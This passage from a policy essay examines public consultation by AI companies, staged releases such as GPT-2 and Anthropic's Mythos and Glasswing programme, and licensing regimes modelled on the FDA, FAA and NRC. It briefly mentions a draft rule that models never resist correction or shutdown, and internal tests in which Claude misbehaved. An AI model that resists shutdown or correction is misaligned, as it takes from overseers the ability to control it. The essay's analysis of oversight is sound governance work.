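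The exercise had one known effect on a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company added a principle about respecting and accommodating people with disabilities and left most of the others unchanged. Its account of how Anthropic makes release decisions mentions testing, monitoring, gradual access and the company's scaling policy, but no public input.

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering outside teams ten $100,000 grants to experiment with ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' methods ranged from video discussions to software for finding agreement between opposed groups. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for now.

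OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later project that compared public views with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

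The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of responses, as the method suggests, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have ranked popular answers higher regardless of what the Spec required.

Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and AI models drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political persuasion. Such a danger is a fair reason to reject a proposal, but also a reason to tell participants about it and ask again. OpenAI didn't go back to participants to check whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

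Meta has used something closer to a citizens' panel. With Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. They read briefing material, met online in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. They discussed how chatbots should deal with users, including whether a chatbot may remember past conversations or act like a human. Participants were fairly comfortable with both as long as users knew. In a 2024 forum, people from countries including India and Nigeria discussed AI agents. These designs produce more considered opinions than a quick vote, but Meta made no commitment to follow them, and outsiders have little evidence for judging what changed in its products.

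Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, used the older method of written comment. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) and gave the public six weeks to respond. It had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups (Help Net Security, 2026, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*). The company planned to publish a revised version later that year and use it to develop models from 2027. It had not trained any existing models on the draft, so comments could still make a difference.

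Microsoft asked whether an idea like "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test, and how its draft AI code should treat several AI agents working together. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, also wanted views on how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Unveils Draft AI Code Emphasising Human Control And Shutdown*. Microsoft also asked how AI development can keep advancing within safety limits, which assumes that it should advance. The draft requires models never to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but point out that it doesn't settle who controls the switch and decides when to use it.

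Anthropic has since consulted more widely and less formally. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what it means for an AI system to have good character. One session gave researchers the idea for a tool that Claude could call mid-task to remind itself of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests when it had the tool. The outsiders influenced Anthropic's work here because they had a useful idea, although Anthropic made no promise to act on what they said.

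Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses their answers mainly to illustrate benefits, such as a lawyer who has started reading *Hamlet* and a worker who found time to cook with their mother, so the answers read more like testimonials than advice. A survey of users also can't represent people who avoid the product.

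### Who asks whether to release?

All these company exercises were about how a model should behave or what people want from it. No company used them to ask a representative group of the public whether a particular model should be released, to whom, or after which tests. Pollsters have put questions like these to thousands of Americans, but the companies that make the decisions seem not to have.

There are a few partial exceptions:

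- **Expert advice on a release.** OpenAI consulted specialists about GPT-2, and Salesforce worked through the Partnership on AI's questions before it released CTRL. Neither asked the public.
- **A choice between releases.** In February 2025 Sam Altman polled his followers on the social network X about OpenAI's next open-source project. They could choose a model about as capable as o3-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, or the best model that would run on a phone. Anyone on X could vote, and "neither" was not an option.
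- **Talks about a pause.** In June 2026 Anthropic planned discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other developers about how the industry might slow or pause development, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). This comes closest in substance, although it concerned development across the industry, not the release of one model.

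Companies have some legitimate reasons for the gap. A developer can't describe an unreleased model's hacking capabilities to a thousand strangers without informing rivals and attackers. A six-week comment period would be a long delay for a frontier model. Questions about a model's behaviour also suit surveys, because people can say which of two answers they prefer.

But the gap also suits the companies. A company can change a chatbot's manners cheaply and easily reverse the change, whereas public rejection of a release could cost it billions. Secrecy explains why companies don't ask about a particular unreleased model, but they could still ask in advance about a whole class of models, such as those that find software flaws.

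Meanwhile, companies are working out testing rules among themselves. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a laboratory-funded body to coordinate tests before deployment. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that self-regulation works for brokers because a government agency supervises it, and that the AI body would have no such supervisor.

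### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that more consultation is the wrong goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) he makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. Much of AI isn't the kind of thing that needs democratic approval. Governments have to justify their power to coerce people, but a company that designs a product doesn't coerce anyone.
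2. Democracies already have legislatures, agencies and courts, so new forums duplicate them.
3. Taking part costs time and money, which favours people who have plenty of both.
4. Participants can overlook moral problems or create new ones, because a popular decision can still be unjust.
5. More participation doesn't cure the injustices that lead people to call for it.

Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that make and carry out policy.

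His first objection works well for a chatbot's tone but less well for a release that puts strangers at risk, since they need some protection whether or not anyone has coerced them. The second was weaker in practice than in theory, because for years existing institutions had few rules about releasing frontier models. The point about cost is the hardest to answer. Good citizens' panels pay participants and choose them by lot, but organisers can't do this for every decision, and an open call for comments does neither.

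Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), in which an organisation involves people mainly so that it can say it did. Rose is more hopeful in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He argues that companies and governments have lost the public's trust and could regain it by letting public concern shape the technology. He expects this to ease anxiety and encourage people to use AI. A sceptic would reply that a company wants those results even if it changes nothing in response to public concern.

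Publishing the evidence is one defence against the charge that consultation is only publicity, because it lets outsiders check how a company treated the answers. Anthropic released its participants' votes, and OpenAI released its data and explained which kinds of proposal it had turned down. But outsiders still can't make a company change its mind, and both companies chose the questions.

Organised groups can also capture a consultation. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the nine private forums on AI that the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held in 2023. Technology executives had remarkable access to senators, while the press and public could not watch. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer to open the meetings, and they think the secrecy helped to defeat later bills. Schumer blamed Republicans, and secrecy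 was probably not the main reason the bills failed. But the Senate never published a full record, so nobody can check what the executives told the senators. Openness alone may not prevent this kind of capture, because a lobby can fill a public meeting with its supporters. Selecting a panel's members at random protects it better, though a lobby can still try to influence the briefing material.

### Measuring how much power changes hands

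Hopeful and sceptical readers disagree partly about how much power a consultation transfers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes the Democracy Levels Framework to measure this. At level 0, a single authority, such as a company, makes all the decisions in some area. Higher levels depend on how many powers a democratic process has gained. It may inform the authority's decisions, specify the options, make the decisions itself, start a process without an invitation, or settle how such decisions get made. The framework assesses the quality of the process separately and includes a tool for judging how much democracy suits a particular decision.

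This improves on Arnstein's ladder in two ways. It separates a well-run panel with no power from a sham, and it allows a company to get different scores for different decisions. Anthropic's public constitution informed one decision about Claude's values, so the company ranks just above level 0 on that decision, but it would still be at level 0 on whether to release Claude. When a company announces that it has "democratised" its AI, people could therefore ask which decisions it means.

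A consultation can rank high on a scale of public influence without improving important decisions. A binding vote among badly informed people could do more damage than sound advice that a company is free to ignore, and a company could score highly by handing over decisions it doesn't care about.

Some proposals would give the public more power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select three constitutions for AI models after three months of training. Developers, research groups and the public could all submit candidates, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore the council's choices, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that require them. Ordinary people would therefore make a decision with financial consequences for developers. That decision would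 cover how models behave rather than whether they are released, so a company could still release a dangerous model that follows an approved constitution.

Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compares developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Companies and countries might likewise all prefer a slower pace if they could trust one another to keep to it. Evaluators can't provide that trust when the companies invite them and set the thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of both developers and governments.

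Such an assembly would address a question that companies have avoided in their own exercises, and it would give a say to people outside the United States and China. But the Cambridge board mattered because a council with legal power was waiting for its report. A world assembly would have no such council to report to, so its influence would depend on governments or developers agreeing beforehand to act on its decisions.

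## How does staged release work, and who gets a say in it?

Even a well-informed citizens' assembly can only guess how people will use a model that nobody outside the company has tried. Staged release reduces the guessing by letting the developer see what happens at each stage before moving to the next.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses rely on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow".

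Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge still thought control was possible, and that he advised societies to keep alternatives open and to prefer technologies whose faults people can find and correct.

The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators may not understand a new kind of factory, for example, but they know the effects of its smoke. Risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, or when the harm depends on how people respond to it. A general-purpose AI model has both problems, so a lot about it becomes clear only once people use it.

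### When is a pilot worth its cost?

Suppose a model would bring 20 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause 100 units of harm. If the company releases it at once, society has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 80, which is an average gain of 10.

Now suppose the company first runs a harmless pilot that costs 2, and cancels the release if the pilot's users find the flaw. If they would find it 80% of the time, the chance of releasing a flawed model falls from 10% to 2%, and the average gain rises to 14.4. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the average gain is 9.6, which is less than without the pilot. The pilot raises the average gain only if users would find the flaw more than 25% of the time.

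| Plan | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 10 |
| Pilot whose users find the flaw 80% of the time | 14.4 |
| The same, but users also wrongly condemn a tenth of sound models | 12.6 |
| Pilot whose users find the flaw 20% of the time | 9.6 |
| Pilot whose findings the company ignores | 8 |

Staged release works as a test only if early users use the model in ways that expose its problems. That is less likely when a programme admits only trustworthy people. A hospital's security team can discover that a model breaks things by accident, but it won't show what a criminal would do with the model.

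Users also have to be free to report what they find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results.

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. A company that has already promised the model to customers may run a careful pilot and still be unable to act on the results.

### GPT-2

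On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several plausible paragraphs. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a much smaller version instead.

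Shevlane interviewed some of the staff involved. They had been trying out the model during 2018, and colleagues had told one senior employee not to release it before that November's US elections. That winter he used it to generate fake news about Brexit and was alarmed by how good it had become. The staff also wanted to set a precedent. They expected much more dangerous models within a few years and thought researchers should get used to holding things back before it mattered. When Google researchers mentioned in January 2019 that a related model might write long, realistic articles, the staff decided to go public first.

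OpenAI had no published schedule in February. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it put out the second version, and eventually released four:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with it |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | It had studied misuse with partners, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
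| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower figures for the first three.)

From May, OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with selected partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* named four of them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the output. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists might use the model.

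One of the partners found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In the post releasing the third version of GPT-2, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. The Middlebury researchers showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

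Detection worked less well than OpenAI had hoped. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector misclassified 5% of both the machine-written and human posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones.

OpenAI took the final step partly because it seemed small. Readers gave the full version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. This reasoning is reasonable, but a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can make a large change over several releases without ever asking whether the total change was wise.

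The finding that nobody had misused GPT-2 is also weak evidence. Once people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not monitor how they used them, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

### Did withholding GPT-2 achieve anything?

OpenAI was counting on other capable groups to hold back too, and for a while many did. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld their largest models. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he would publish a replica of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

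That restraint lasted about six months. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a replica of the full model. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, neither of the two students behind the replica had a background in language modelling. Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model, in September. By November, OpenAI could still have stopped the release, but stopping would have protected very little. Its main reason for finishing the schedule was to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

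Reactions had been divided from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some AI researchers had thought the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reports that academic language specialists were mostly hostile, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media attention.

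They had a point about novelty. On one standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia, GPT-2 scored 17.48, against a previous record of 18.3 (lower is better). In Shevlane's view, AI advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which one makes a model dangerous. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is impressive, so rivals take the warning as a boast. Still, a small gain on a test can come with a large change in what people can do with a model, and OpenAI's staff thought the quality of GPT-2's writing was new.

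The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a better criticism. It objected that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had given journalists but not academics access to the full model. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the model. But it rejected the company's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, because no manufacturer was going to fix society's vulnerability to fake news and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF wanted laboratories to consult a wider range of researchers and policy experts before making such release decisions.

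OpenAI had shown drafts of its announcement to a few outsiders, including the law professors Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof, and it later produced much of the evidence that EFF found missing. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and partners itself, and it published the evidence only after it had set the precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people might misuse what they release. A reader can accept that argument and still agree with EFF about the process.

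GPT-2 now looks harmless, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong to wait. Nine months was a short delay to accept if the staff couldn't rule out serious harm. It is less clear that the delay prevented any harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic used staged release for a different purpose, to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some who might take less care. It therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

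A head start like this can be worthwhile even if early users find nothing wrong with the model. In the earlier example, suppose the pilot reveals no flaw but gives outsiders time to prepare, which cuts the possible damage from 100 to 60. The average gain is then 12, compared with 10 for immediate release. The benefit depends on how much repair work the defenders finish in the time they have.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

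Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148.

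Open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, repaired flaws much more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by the same date Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws and could confirm repairs for only 97, or 6%. Some of the flaws had been reported only recently, and careful repairs take time, but several maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

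Anthropic needed outside users to discover this. It concluded that the shortage had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, and said it would gradually shift its support accordingly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check this. Mozilla's result is some evidence against his claim about Mythos, but it compares Mythos with an older Claude model on a different version of Firefox, not with a rival's model. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic can't publish unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, but it could let independent researchers examine them in confidence.

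### One model, two levels of access

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to the programme. It said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, and that no developer had yet built them as far as it knew.

One week later, Anthropic launched a model of the same class to the public. It could do so because it released the model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the two differed only in the limits on what users could do. If a Fable user asked about a high-risk subject in cybersecurity or biology, software filters blocked the answer, and in most cases the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*,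 2026).

The two announcements may be consistent. In the first, Anthropic discussed safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate security work while blocking attacks. Fable's filters could be cruder because vetted defenders could use Mythos. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether the filters were robust enough, and Anthropic both tested them and decided they were.

The split makes staging more flexible than it was with GPT-2. OpenAI could only choose how large a model to publish, whereas Anthropic can open individual subjects to individual groups. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* describes a planned programme that would lift the biology and chemistry limits for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity limits. Anthropic can also withdraw access, because both versions run on servers it controls or rents.

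Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the intermediate version, 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations. When Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models in November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos. After seven months of staging, the public had the models' general abilities but not the riskiest ones. It isn't clear that the public will ever get access to those, and perhaps some of them should stay restricted.

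### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI has let in many more people. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a limited pilot. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. They could use a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. For example, it will help an analyst check a program for malware without the source code.

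Individuals apply through ChatGPT and can reach higher tiers by verifying themselves more thoroughly, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. Organisations fill in a form describing their intended use of the model and sign a contract. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids participants to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. The company also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

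Anthropic picked organisations whose software matters to many people, while OpenAI mainly checked who the applicants were and what they wanted to do. OpenAI's method is fairer to small firms that nobody would think to invite, and it brings in more varied users, who are more likely to run into unexpected problems.

Wider access also makes it more likely that a criminal will get in. If each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used by a criminal, the chance that at least one is rises from 0.5% with 50 accounts to 39% with 5,000. How much this matters depends on what a criminal could do before the company noticed, which is a reason to combine wide access with close monitoring.

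### Who chooses the early users?

In all these cases the developer chose. The US government also had some influence in 2026. It refused at one point to let Glasswing expand, issued an export-control order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, and had a part in the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. No outside body represented the people who were waiting for access.

Anthropic chose the June group mainly by whether a successful attack on a partner's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, and many of those left out benefit when a supplier fixes a program they use. But a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. A hospital that installs updates late may be in more danger after the fix than before, and it wouldn't qualify for access under this criterion.

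Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools. By June, about 200 had joined or been invited, which is at most about one in a thousand. Anthropic offered the others a security product based on its public models, and gave some of its Glasswing tools to trusted security teams on request.

The order of admission was also a choice about whom to protect first. The launch partners included a large bank, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that healthcare, power and water had not been well represented in the first group. The choice may have had good practical reasons, since a bank has a large security staff who can start at once. But nobody asked the public whether banks or hospitals should come first.

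Foreign governments have more at stake than most, because a tool that repairs software can also be used to break into it. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Anthropic intended to give the US and allied governments access before any general release. OpenAI gave its cybersecurity model to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*. A government without early access has to trust an American company to keep the model away from people who would use it against that government's citizens.

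Leaving out independent researchers weakens staged release as a test more than any other omission. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic, and nearly all partners gain from keeping their access. They have strong reason to report flaws in their own software but less reason to publicly criticise the model or the programme.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users. Auditors would then have less to fear from the developer, and the board could include people whom the developer would overlook. Somebody would have to appoint the board's members, who would need to work quickly and keep secrets, since they would have to know what an unreleased model can do. A small committee could manage these problems. But unless the board could also postpone the next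 stage, the developer could still ignore everything the early users found.

### Open weights and rivals

Publishing the weights at any stage makes that stage permanent. If the Middlebury researchers' propaganda experiment had turned into a real campaign, OpenAI could have cancelled the largest GPT-2 but not taken back the smaller ones. A leak has the same effect, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to learn what it can while it still hosts the model. Even then, it will miss the problems that appear only once people alter the model.

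A rival can also end a staged release, because cancelling a flawed model saves society nothing if a competitor releases an equally flawed one in the meantime. In the earlier example, the pilot costs 2 and saves society 6.4 on average by allowing a flawed release to be cancelled. If the chance of a competitor releasing such a model is above about 69%, the pilot is no longer worth running as a test.

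Shevlane explains why it was hard for AI researchers to wait for one another in 2019. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at one major conference the following year, and more than half the papers came from universities, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Most of the methods behind GPT-2 were already public, and researchers' careers depended on publishing more.

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model today, so an agreement to wait would need fewer parties. But the rewards for breaking it are much larger, and the leading developer's head start is short. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities only two months later.

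## How would a licence for AI models work?

A developer that holds a model back can lose out to a rival that doesn't. A licensing requirement addresses this, at least within one country, by barring all companies from releasing a model until an authority approves it.

The United States has no such law for AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. But Conner (2026) calls the unpublished federal framework that followed "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Companies and legislators have since proposed something closer to a real licence, but most of these proposals lack at least one of its main parts.

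### The parts of a licence

A licensing law must specify when a licence is required, what standard a product must meet, and who has to prove what. It must also specify who does the testing, who decides and how long they have, how a company can appeal, and how the authority can withdraw its approval.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose testers examine 100 models. They can show that 60 are safe and 5 are dangerous, but they can't tell whether the other 35 are safe. With the same tests and the same standard, 60 models reach the public if the developer has to prove safety, and 95 do if the government has to prove danger.

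Time limits can shift the burden too, depending on what happens when the authority misses one. Under the US drug law of 1938, an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly calling its application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

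### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Besides the FDA, the table covers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). All three agencies place the burden of proof on the company.

| Part | New medicine (FDA) | New airliner (FAA) | Nuclear plant (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Selling the drug; human trials need an earlier clearance | The design, then its production, then each aircraft | Building the plant and running it |
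| Standard | Safe, and effective in well-controlled trials | Detailed design rules; a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety |
| Who tests | The company; the FDA checks the data and inspects sites | The manufacturer, whose own employees do much of the checking for the FAA | The applicant; NRC staff and a committee of independent experts review its analysis |
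| Who decides | FDA officials | FAA officials | The commission or its staff |
| Time | A target of 6 or 10 months for the main review | No fixed limit; often several years | Often years; a 2025 executive order called for 18 months at most |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then a court | A safety board if the FAA suspends a certificate, then a court | The commission, then a court |
| Withdrawal | After a hearing, or at once for an imminent hazard | The FAA can ground a type of aircraft at once | The NRC can order a shutdown at once |
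| The public's part | Advisory committee meetings, usually with time for anyone to speak | Written comments on design rules | A hearing for people whose interests the plant may affect |

All three agencies depend on companies to test their own products. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf, and its own engineers didn't fully understand a flight-control system that could push the nose down. Boeing had also obtained approval for the MAX as a variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. An AI developer could likewise present each model as a small change to the last one.

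The public has a role in each system, but usually a weak one. FDA advisory committees consist mainly of outside specialists. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the FDA departed from their advice in 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. It can also be more lenient. In 2020, 10 of 11 committee members rejected the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and one was unsure, but the FDA approved the drug the next year, and three members resigned.

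Protest has sometimes achieved more than speaking at a meeting. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. Their campaign helped bring about the 1992 rules under which the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit. The activists helped change the standard for approving these drugs, but the FDA still judged each drug itself.

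The public can't take part in certifying a particular aircraft, but they can comment on the rules. More than 200 people and organisations commented on the FAA's plan to return the 737 MAX to service, including relatives of people who had died in its crashes. The FAA made only minor changes to the plan.

The NRC gives the public the strongest formal right, since people near a proposed plant can demand a hearing if they raise a specific objection. But opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island won through their elected officials. In 1983 the county government, with the state governor's support, refused to help with the evacuation planning that the plant needed. The owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion, without ever running it commercially. The NRC, which residents had failed to persuade, granted a full operating licence weeks later.

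### Early proposals for AI

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which shaped much of the later debate. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it and keep monitoring it afterwards. It suggested that governments might enforce these four steps by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. Leading developers have since voluntarily adopted versions of the four steps, but Congress has not created a licence.

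A 2025 bill in the US Congress came fairly close to a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and pay daily fines if they refused. However, the bill set no standard that a model had to meet.

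The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different system, called "regulatory markets". The government licenses private regulators, and each AI company has to buy supervision from one of them. Officials set the outcome they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and the private regulators compete to find the cheapest way to achieve it. An agency revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients do too much harm. Dean Ball's certification scheme is similar but voluntary.

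Regulatory markets separate aims from means much as Christiano recommended, because elected officials would choose the outcome. But it is hard to judge a regulator by outcomes when disasters are rare. A careless regulator that lets through one disaster in every 100 releases has a 61% chance of a clean record after 50 releases. A careful one that lets through one in 1,000 has a 95% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. An agency could give each regulator a model with known faults and see which regulators find them, though this tests only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

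### What the developers propose

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licences from companies that broke its rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint clause by clause and shows that the company now asks for much less. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend stronger safeguards but could not approve or block a release. That decision would rest with the developer, which would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, much as drug companies before 1962 could sell a new drug if the regulator did not act in time.

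Khan argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation close to advisory, and that the evaluation is weakest when CAISI is busiest. A short extension would be a better response to a missed deadline. Publishing the findings would still put some pressure on a company, which would have to explain to customers, and perhaps later to a court, why it ignored a warning. But Khan points out that neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

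OpenAI also writes that the pace of AI should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", and calls for democratic processes to decide it. The blueprint would give the public reports, but Khan notes that it leaves out the public notice and comment that normally accompany binding federal rules.

Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted rules modelled on the FAA's, under which the government could block or reverse an unsafe release. But under the company's detailed plan, a developer could release a model unless an agency stepped in, whereas an airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it.

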